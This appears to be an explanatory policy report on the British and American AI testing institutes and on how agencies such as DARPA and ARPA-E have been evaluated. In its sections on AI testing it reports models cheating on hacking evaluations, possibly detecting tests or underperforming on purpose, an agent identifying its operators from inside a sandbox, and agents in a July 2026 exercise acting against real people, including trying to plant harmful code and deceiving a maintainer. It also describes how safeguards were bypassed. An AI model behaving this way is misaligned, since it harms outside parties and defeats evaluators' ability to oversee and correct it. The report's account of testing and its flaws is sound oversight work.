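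The narrower plan may still be the better investment, depending on how much of the work would have happened without ARIA. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the gatekeeper had a 10% chance of working and a 5% chance of worldwide adoption if it did, and would then have removed 60% of the risk from advanced AI. Its expected reduction would be 0.3% of the risk (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.6). If verified software has an 80% chance of working and a 40% chance of wide use if it does, but removes only 2% of the risk, its expected reduction is 0.64%. If companies would have done half of the verification work anyway, ARIA's contribution falls to 0.32%, about the same as for the gatekeeper, which few others were trying to build.

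## Testing frontier AI inside government: the British and American institutes

Researchers find out what an AI model has learned to do by testing it rather than by mathematical proof. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to run such tests for the government. Both have since been renamed. The British institute publishes new results most months. The American one has a fraction of the British institute's budget, stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026 and has no permanent head.

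### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI and is part of DSIT, the science ministry. Ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Its technical staff has grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to over 100. The institute is close to the top of government. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the interim director who took over in September 2025 had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

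No British law requires a company to hand over a model before release, so AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The companies get free testing by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons or state hackers that a private firm would struggle to learn.

A typical evaluation runs as follows:

1. **Access.** The developer provides the model, often before release. To measure what the model can do at its most dangerous, AISI tests it with the filters that normally block harmful requests switched off.
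2. **Choice of tests.** Some are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Others ask for a long piece of work, such as a laboratory protocol, or put the model in a simulated company network and tell it to break in. Experts also try to get past the model's safeguards, and controlled trials measure how much AI helps people with a task.
3. **Human baseline.** People with doctorates or similar experience answer the same questions. They scored 38% on AISI's biology set and 48% on its chemistry set.
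4. **Runs.** The model usually attempts each task ten times, because its answers vary. It may have tools such as web search.
5. **Checking.** Staff examine the record of each attempt to see whether the model solved the task as intended. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.
6. **Reporting.** AISI tells the developer and British security officials what it found. It publishes some results but leaves out the details of the most dangerous tasks.

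Test results depend heavily on how much computing the testers allow. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes which tasks an agent can solve and how fast AI appears to be improving, so a test with too little computing can make a model look safer than it is. A model may also detect that it is being tested, and could then behave better than usual or hide what it can do. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent that was confined to an isolated test computer but still worked out which organisation was running it and who one of the operators was.

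Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 uses, 100 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A million uses by the public would produce about 1,000 cases.

### What two years of tests found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sums up the institute's first two years of testing. Abilities had risen quickly in every field that AISI tested:

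| Task | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified versions of copying itself to other computers | 5% (2023) | 60% |

AISI also asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for a virology experiment. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet (the plausible range was 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a success rate of 54% in the AI group, not 94%. A feasible protocol is still a long way from a successful experiment, which also requires equipment and practical laboratory skill.

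The safeguards on the best-protected models were improving too. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as past those of a model released six months earlier. At that ratio, an attack that took 15 minutes on the older model would take ten hours on the newer one, which is enough to discourage most people, though probably not a well-funded team. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

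Safeguards also offer little protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A company that protects its closed model well therefore gives the rest of society several months to prepare for open-weight models with similar abilities.

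AISI's estimates of how fast AI models are improving at hacking soon became out of date. It measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that by February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Newer models then exceeded that trend as well.

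### Five months to build, five hours to beat

The December 2026 hacking test was the hardest AISI had set. AISI's earlier simulated network, The Last Ones, was small and poorly defended. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to take over that network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, AISI reported.

AISI then spent five months building a better-protected network, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders deliberately left no way in, whereas The Last Ones had contained a weakness for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in anyway, without human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*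 (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so twelve straight successes do not prove that the model always succeeds. Even a 78% success rate would be alarming at $168 an attempt, because an attacker who fails can try again.

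The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply in public use, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start. Security staff would have had many hours to notice an intruder. But many organisations have weaker protection than Zero Energy and nobody monitoring their networks at night.

OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its own scale, and AISI said that its results supported the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. The test is good evidence for the second ability but weaker evidence for the first, because a single simulated network cannot represent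 many real ones.

The result also leaves AISI short of hard tests. Once a model succeeds every time, AISI cannot use the network to tell whether the next model is more dangerous, except by measuring how quickly and cheaply it succeeds.

### When a test reached real people

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents that were supposed to be solving a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

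Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs (21%) with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear to have no legitimate solution, but agents also took such actions when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. It acknowledged that it had accepted this risk with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

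AISI's remedies resemble those of biodefence laboratories, which face the same problem. It is restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checking that each task has a proper solution. It also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In September AISI reported that, in simulations of the same kind of misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra took unapproved actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations let AISI study the problem without involving the public, although an agent may act differently if it infers that it is in one.

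### What the developers changed

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, but gives no examples. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them, in order to address the whole class of weakness. OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them from the American institute.

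Since then, most of the visible findings have come from the British institute. Transformer noted in mid-2026 that the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by its American counterpart.

These are real improvements, but they are also the changes a company has most reason to make, since flaws in its safeguards are embarrassing and often easy to fix. The companies' own testers would have found some of the flaws eventually. No company is publicly known to have abandoned a model because of what AISI found.

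AISI also funds research on alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In February 2026 its Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects, and new partners brought the total funding to £27 million, a little under half the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. AISI's own staff work on related problems, such as detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. They compared ten detection methods in a December 2025 exercise.

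Testers can show that a safeguard fails, but other people have to invent a better one. If AISI's tests keep finding that models are unsafe, the grants can help pay for that work.

### The American institute and its three names

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. At first, the American institute worked closely with the British one. The two signed an agreement in April 2024 and jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them.

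In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order signed on 29 September 2026, made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Under the order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

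Leadership turnover damaged the American institute more than its changes of name did. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

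In mid-2026 CAISI still had respected staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But it was small, and Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many people.

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer says that AISI has almost six times as much. The figures differ mainly because Transformer includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which brings the American total to $15 million this year. AISI's budget of £60 million a year is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is eight times CAISSI's funding without the loan and 5.3 times the total with it. Transformer's "almost six" would need a British budget nearer $90 million,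 so it may have used another year's figure or exchange rate. The one-eighth figure is the better long-term guide because the loan will run out.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an order that moved the most sensitive testing elsewhere. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

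1. The agencies develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
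4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. If those partners received the model a month before everyone else, the government could have it for two months before the public did. But taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

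The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, and the Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST. The tests cover only hacking, so a model would not become a covered frontier model just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and set priorities for patches. This could help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software.

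A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI and had told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Afterwards, in July, AISI posted a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models at hacking. So CAISI was still testing, and at least one of its findings, which suited the administration, reached the public through a foreign government's website.

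### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

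Clayton leads it. The other members named were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI.

Trump did not say what powers the force would have or who would oversee it, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. A coordinating body could be useful, since responsibility for AI is spread across at least half a dozen agencies. But the force would not replace a testing institute, because its announced remit does not include examining models.

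The week before, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Trump had called for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises. CAISI would be the obvious body to check, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House.

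### Secrecy and closeness to power

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help anyone who wanted to copy the attack. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the tests. AISI holds back the details of its most dangerous tasks too, so the disagreement is over how much to withhold.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted the security argument but wanted CAISI to publish where possible. In a letter to two White House officials, Budd (2026) argued that companies and outside researchers build on CAISI's work. He also pointed to its published findings on security weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. CAISI had used these findings to warn American businesses against using the models, and the warning would have been of little use to them if it had been classified.

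A classified process also makes mistakes harder to find. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and judges which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes that research centres such as Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses assess the models first, leaving the final decision to government officials. These centres have staff with security clearances and take no money from AI developers. But they depend on money from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage as well as a security measure.

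Supporters of the White House's closer involvement with CAISSI told the Associated Press that it could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring in more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. ARPA faced the same suspicion over its nuclear-test research in the 1970s.

British experience suggests that a testing body can work closely with political leaders and still publish embarrassing information. Leung advises the prime minister and AISI works with the intelligence services, but AISI published an account of its own security failure. People worry about CAISSI because it combines an informal reporting line, no permanent director and a ban on publication. If the White House changed a finding, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with.

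CAISI's weakness showed most clearly in mid-2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested the model only days earlier. Yet Transformer reports that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The administration later also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. The American government can evidently hold back a model even though its executive order disclaims any licensing system, but so far its decisions have not depended much on test results.

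### Testing without the power to delay a release

AISI has the opposite problem. It has plenty of evidence but cannot delay a model's release. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI, which had rated the model "Critical", launched it with safeguards within about a week, and AISI published its results on 1 December. If AISI had thought the safeguards too weak, it could have told OpenAI, ministers or the public, but it could not have stopped the launch.

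Such a body can still reduce risk by giving useful findings to people who are free to act on them. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. A water company, for example, can improve its defences whatever OpenAI decides. Early results are especially useful because an open-weight model with similar abilities may follow, between March and June 2027 if the recent lag of four to seven months holds. AISI cautions, however, that past gaps do not show whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

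Some invented figures show where the lack of power matters. Suppose tests find 80% of the serious problems in new models. Three-quarters of the problems found take a few days to fix, and companies fix 90% of those. Fixing the other quarter would mean months of delay, which companies accept only 20% of the time.

- Without legal powers, the tests lead to a fix for 58% of all serious problems: 0.8 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2).
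- With the power to delay any release until the company has fixed what the testers found, the share rises to 80%.
- If companies reacted to that power by cooperating less, and the tests then found only 55% of the problems, the share would fall to 55%.

Voluntary testing works nearly as well as compulsory testing for problems that are easy to fix, but badly for hard ones. The hard ones may well include the most dangerous, such as a model that deceives its operators in ways nobody yet knows how to train out. The argument against legal powers is that companies, which now let AISI switch off their filters and discuss unreleased models with it, might be more guarded with an inspector who could stop a launch. A law could reduce this problem by also requiring access, though it is easier to compel a company to hand over a model than to make its engineers helpful.

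Britain has not yet given AISI such powers. The Labour government promised in 2024 to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Its December 2025 factsheet instead described a "context-based" approach, in which existing regulators oversee the use of AI in their own sectors. A medical regulator can judge an AI diagnostic tool this way, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that can break into company networks. In mid-2026 Transformer still described AISI as lacking direct regulatory powers.

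In the United States, a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June 2026. The bill would write CAISI's role into law, authorise $20 million for it and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. A legal basis would make the centre harder to sideline, although it would still have only a quarter of AISI's budget. A draft bill that has not been introduced, the Great American AI Act, would go further by authorising $100 million and having CAISI license private auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore its recommendations.

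## How research agencies have been evaluated

No research agency can report how far it has lowered the chance of a catastrophe, although Britain's AI Security Institute can report how often a model breaks into a simulated network. Evaluators have mostly asked whether anybody used an agency's results, which is easier to answer. A few economists have also compared the companies an agency funded with companies it turned down.

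### Histories of chosen projects

DARPA paid the Institute for Defense Analyses to write a detailed account of the agency's work up to 1990. *DARPA Technical Accomplishments Volume II* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991) covers 21 projects, including stealth aircraft, the Arecibo radio telescope and Project Defender's Pacific radars. Each history follows a project from its origins and ends with observations on its success.

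The researchers chose projects that had important results and good enough records. They dropped some that had become highly classified and others that people were still arguing over. They also gave up on most of DARPA's materials research because so many organisations had contributed that they could not isolate DARPA's part, although they thought its influence there was especially broad. Cheney and Van Atta later noted that managers talk more freely about programmes DARPA has publicised, which is another source of bias.

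Such histories can show how a result reached its users, but not how often this happens. They are also weak evidence about what causes success. According to the Congressional Research Service, the final volume concluded that DARPA did best when the agency and the Pentagon had a clear sense of mission. That is plausible, but projects chosen for their important results include too few failures to test it. If 80% of DARPA's successes and 80% of its failures had a clear mission, a clear mission would not explain why some projects succeeded.

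### Counting what the military adopted

In May 2001 the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, tried to measure how much DARPA technology had passed to the armed forces, again at DARPA's expense. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson, 2001) listed 124 unclassified products that had made the move over forty years, or about three a year. It left out about 20 classified ones.

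To calculate a success rate, they also followed 18 programmes that DARPA had begun in fiscal year 1991. Twelve of them (67%) had led to something the military adopted. The researchers would have expected 18–25%, based on a study of private industry.

The 67% figure probably overstates DARPA's success rate. Nine of the 18 programmes either existed to put new technology into military equipment or shared costs with industry through consortia. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine (56%). The Richardson study also counted a product as soon as it entered a major development programme, even if no soldier ever used it, and the lowest grade on its scale of impact was "significant". With so few programmes, luck matters too, and 12 successes out of 18 are compatible with an underlying rate between about 44% and 84%.

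But DARPA may also have had unrecorded successes. When the researchers looked closely at the 1991 programmes, they found twice as many transitions as their earlier list for the 1990s had shown for those programmes. Programme managers had left, and contractors often failed to mention DARPA's support. The researchers suspected that defence agencies might have a reason to keep poor records, because Congress had misinterpreted such figures in the past.

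### The auditors' attempt

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, first complained about DARPA's transition records in 1974. In 2015 it examined 150 programmes that DARPA had completed successfully between 2010 and 2014. GAO could not calculate a reliable transition rate even for these successful programmes, because DARPA defined and assessed outcomes inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a programme labelled "follow-on development" that GAO counted as a failed transition because its funding had ended.

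GAO then studied ten randomly chosen programmes and drew its four success factors from them. Two of the factors, demand for the technology and DARPA's sustained interest in the field, were generally visible when a programme started, so managers could use them to choose what to fund. Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor matters.

GAO recommended that DARPA review transition plans at its regular milestones, train managers better and share more technical data from finished programmes. The Pentagon declined, saying that DARPA's director already took part in transition discussions and that an office recorded each programme's final status. By June 2018 DARPA planned no further action, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. DARPA has good reason to protect its managers from paperwork, but keeping consistent records of what happened to 150 programmes would have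 taken little work.

No official review since then appears to have produced a transition rate for DARPA. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) called for better assessment of progress at that unit, a separate Pentagon body that buys commercial technology. GAO later found that the research and engineering office to which DARPA reports needed more authority to align the military's technology priorities.

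Figures exist for other Pentagon programmes but are hard to compare with DARPA's. In 2013 GAO reviewed programmes set up specifically to help technology reach users, and in 2015 it assessed one of them, the Rapid Innovation Program, separately.

| Group | Share that transitioned | Difficulty in comparing it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 DARPA programmes begun in FY1991 | 67% | Half were of types that favour transition |
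| DARPA's Technology Reinvestment Project | 33% | A 1996 projection for technology with civilian uses too |
| Pentagon transition programmes, 2013 | Over 70% | About a quarter of projects went to bodies such as test centres for more work |
| Rapid Innovation Program, 44 finished projects | 50% | Too few projects had finished, and results were poorly measured |
| 150 DARPA programmes completed in FY2010–14 | Unknown | Inconsistent definitions |

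A higher transition rate is not always better. Suppose one agency runs ten safe programmes, each with a 70% chance of producing a benefit worth $1 billion, and another runs ten risky ones, each with a 10% chance of producing $20 billion. The safe agency can expect seven successes worth $7 billion in total, and the risky one a single success worth $20 billion. A director under pressure to raise the transition rate would choose the safe programmes.

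Transition is also not the same as protection. By this measure BioWatch would count as an excellent result.

### The best-measured agency

The strongest statistical evidence on the ARPA model comes from ARPA-E, which the US Department of Energy set up in 2009 to fund risky energy research. In *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) compared ARPA-E's awards with others from the same department, using nearly 4,000 awards made between 2010 and 2015, mostly to businesses and universities. In the working paper, they reported that ARPA-E's awards had at least five times the odds of producing both a scientific paper and a patent. If 2% of the other awards had produced both, at least 9% of ARPA-E's would have.

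A second study followed companies. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, assembled data on 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. ARPA-E had funded 25 of them in 2010. It had turned down others but publicly "encouraged" them, a label that went to only 18% of rejected applications, so these companies were probably close to winning. The researchers adjusted for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, then compared both groups with similar companies that had not applied to ARPA-E:

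| Outcome | Funded by ARPA-E | Rejected but encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–14 | About twice as many | No clear difference |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–17 | No clear difference | About one-tenth as much |
| Bought or listed on a stock market | No clear difference | Less likely |
| Survived to 2019, or bought or listed | No clear difference | Less likely |

The result for patents is fairly firm, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times as many. The result for venture capital is not firm, because the plausible range runs from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much. ARPA-E could have helped its companies raise far more venture capital, or it could have slightly reduced the amount they raised.

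The awardees did much better than the rejected companies, but this could be because ARPA-E chose better companies. Before the awards, 56% of the awardees had venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected companies, and 56% had filed a patent, compared with 38%. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but could not adjust for whatever else the programme directors saw in a proposal. ARPA-E also celebrates patents, so its staff may have encouraged awardees to file more.

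ARPA-E's way of choosing projects makes this problem harder to solve. When a funder ranks proposals by score, evaluators can compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should be nearly equal in quality. ARPA-E's directors rely mainly on their own judgement, as the ARPA model intends, so there is no clear cut-off. In a statement from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the researchers acknowledged that "observational studies cannot prove the effectiveness of any funding agency". They still favoured maintaining or expanding ARPA-E because clean technology could bring large benefits.

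Energy research is unusually easy to evaluate. A public database lists the awards, other offices in the same department make similar ones, and companies' patents and investments can be tracked. ARPA-E also published a list of promising applicants it had rejected. Much less of this evidence is available for defence research. Some of the work is secret, and the main customer is usually a government rather than a market, so venture capital is a poor measure of success. A smallpox vaccine or a sensor for nuclear tests may be valuable even if no investor would fund it.

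ARPA-E's results are therefore some evidence that the model helps people invent things, but little evidence that governments will use the inventions. Even in energy, which has a large commercial market, the study found that companies funded by ARPA-E had no clear business advantage over similar companies. It also did not measure whether ARPA-E reduced pollution.

### Where the ARPA model fits

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that the ARPA model suits research with a practical mission, on a technology at an early stage, in a field where the existing system for turning ideas into products works badly. Many technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. They think an ARPA programme belongs near the start of a new curve, when the technology may still perform worse than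 the one it could replace.

Vela's seismology met all three conditions. It had a clear purpose, the science was young, and almost nobody else was paying for it. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning grant no longer met the third condition. BioWatch's daily collection of filters is a routine operation, so an ARPA-style agency would have little to add.

This argument is more useful for deciding where to try the model than for judging how well it works. Defences against catastrophes often meet the third condition because they have few paying customers, but that also makes it hard to get their results into use.

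### Ten years without a disaster

Evaluators cannot judge defences against rare catastrophes by counting how many occur. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and an agency believes its work has halved this to 0.5%. Ten years without a disaster would provide little evidence that the agency is right, because the chance of that happening is about 90% at the original risk and 95% at the reduced risk.

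1. If the agency's work had no effect, the chance of ten quiet years was 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%.
2. If it halved the risk, the chance was 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%.
3. The quiet decade is therefore only 1.05 times as likely if the work succeeded (95.1 ÷ 90.4).

Someone who began with a 50% belief that the agency had halved the risk should now raise it to about 51%. At this rate, it would take more than 580 years without a disaster to reach 95%. A disaster would also be inconclusive, because it would be only about twice as likely if the work had failed. It should lower the same person's belief from 51% to about 34%.

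Ten years without an incident are also poor evidence that the risk was as low as 1% a year. If it were 7% a year, the chance of a decade without an incident would still be almost 50%.

Evaluators can learn faster from more frequent events. If serious break-ins at power companies fell from ten a year to five, the difference would be obvious within a few years. The 2022 mpox outbreak tested American officials' ability to distribute a vaccine they had bought mainly for smallpox. But a defence that works well against common threats may fail against the rare one that matters most. Better protection against ordinary criminals, for instance, might not stop a hostile state.

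### Secrecy, fame and shared credit

Counts of successes can also be incomplete. A terrorist who gives up a plan because of radiation sensors may never tell anyone, and a government may keep quiet about a plot it has stopped. Both the Institute for Defense Analyses and the Potomac Institute left out classified projects, which may include some of DARPA's most important work.

Different evaluations count the same famous successes. Stealth aircraft appear in the 1991 histories, in Cheney and Van Atta's cases and in GAO's review, but these three accounts describe only one success. Ignoring the largest successes would also be wrong, because a few may account for most of an agency's value. The Navy's chief technology officer made this point to the Potomac researchers, crediting DARPA with changing how wars are fought and warning that "racking and stacking numbers alone is dangerous".

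Shared funding also makes it hard to credit any one agency. BARDA, the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department all helped to pay for the early work on mRNA vaccines. If each counted the vaccines as its own success, they would appear three times in the government's record. Dividing the credit by money would give the Defense Department about 21%, but this does not measure how much of the benefit depended on its funding. Removing any one of the three agencies would have lost the whole benefit if the vaccines needed them all, but none of it if any two would have been enough.

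### Better ways to judge a programme

An agency could record its predictions before a programme starts. DARPA's managers already set "exams" for the research in advance. They could also estimate the chance that the programme will work, say who they expect to use the result and by when, and predict how much harm it would prevent. If managers gave 40 programmes a 30% chance each, about 12 should succeed. Two successes would suggest that the managers had oversold their ideas, and 25 would suggest that they had chosen safer projects than they admitted.

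IARPA came closest to this with its forecasting tournament, which gave the teams numerical targets for each stage. DARPA's Pandemic Prevention Platform also had a target it could clearly miss, a 60-day deadline. By contrast, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme began in the 1980s as a broad push towards AI and after about 1990 became part of a multi-agency effort on supercomputers and networks. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* argues that calling it a failure would be misleading, because there are few ways to measure a programme with such varied aims. Written predictions would have shown which of the original aims DARPA had met, though they would not have prevented the change of direction.

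Simulated attacks, such as those on DARPA's protected helicopter, can measure how well a defence works without waiting for a real attack. But even a defence that stops 20 out of 20 independent simulated attacks could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, because a defence that bad would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 20. Real attackers will also look for methods that the testers did not try. The most informative exercises include the people who have to respond, since a sensor that detects anthrax in an hour is of little use if officials take three days to hand out antibiotics.

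Tracking rejected proposals would help show what would have happened without an agency's funding. If half of the good proposals it rejects get money elsewhere and produce the same result just as soon, many of its funded projects would probably have gone ahead without it too. A lottery among proposals of similar quality would give a fairer comparison, because chance rather than a manager's judgement would decide who got the money. This is impractical for whole DARPA programmes. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 funded programmes and 290 unfunded ones. DARPA completed about 30 a year between 2010 and 2014, so the funded group alone would take nearly ten years to assemble. A lottery among the smaller awards within programmes would be more realistic, although managers would lose some freedom to choose.

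The cheapest improvement would be to check who is using a result five and ten years after its funding ends. The Potomac researchers recommended better tracking in 2001, but GAO found in 2013 that the Pentagon's transition programmes mostly stopped following projects after handing them over. The timing of a check can reverse its conclusion. An evaluator would have recorded a successful transition when the National Intelligence Council took over IARPA's prediction market, but the market had lost its funding by the end of 2020. Moderna had no approved product three years after DARPA's main award to the company, but four years after that it had a COVID-19 vaccine.
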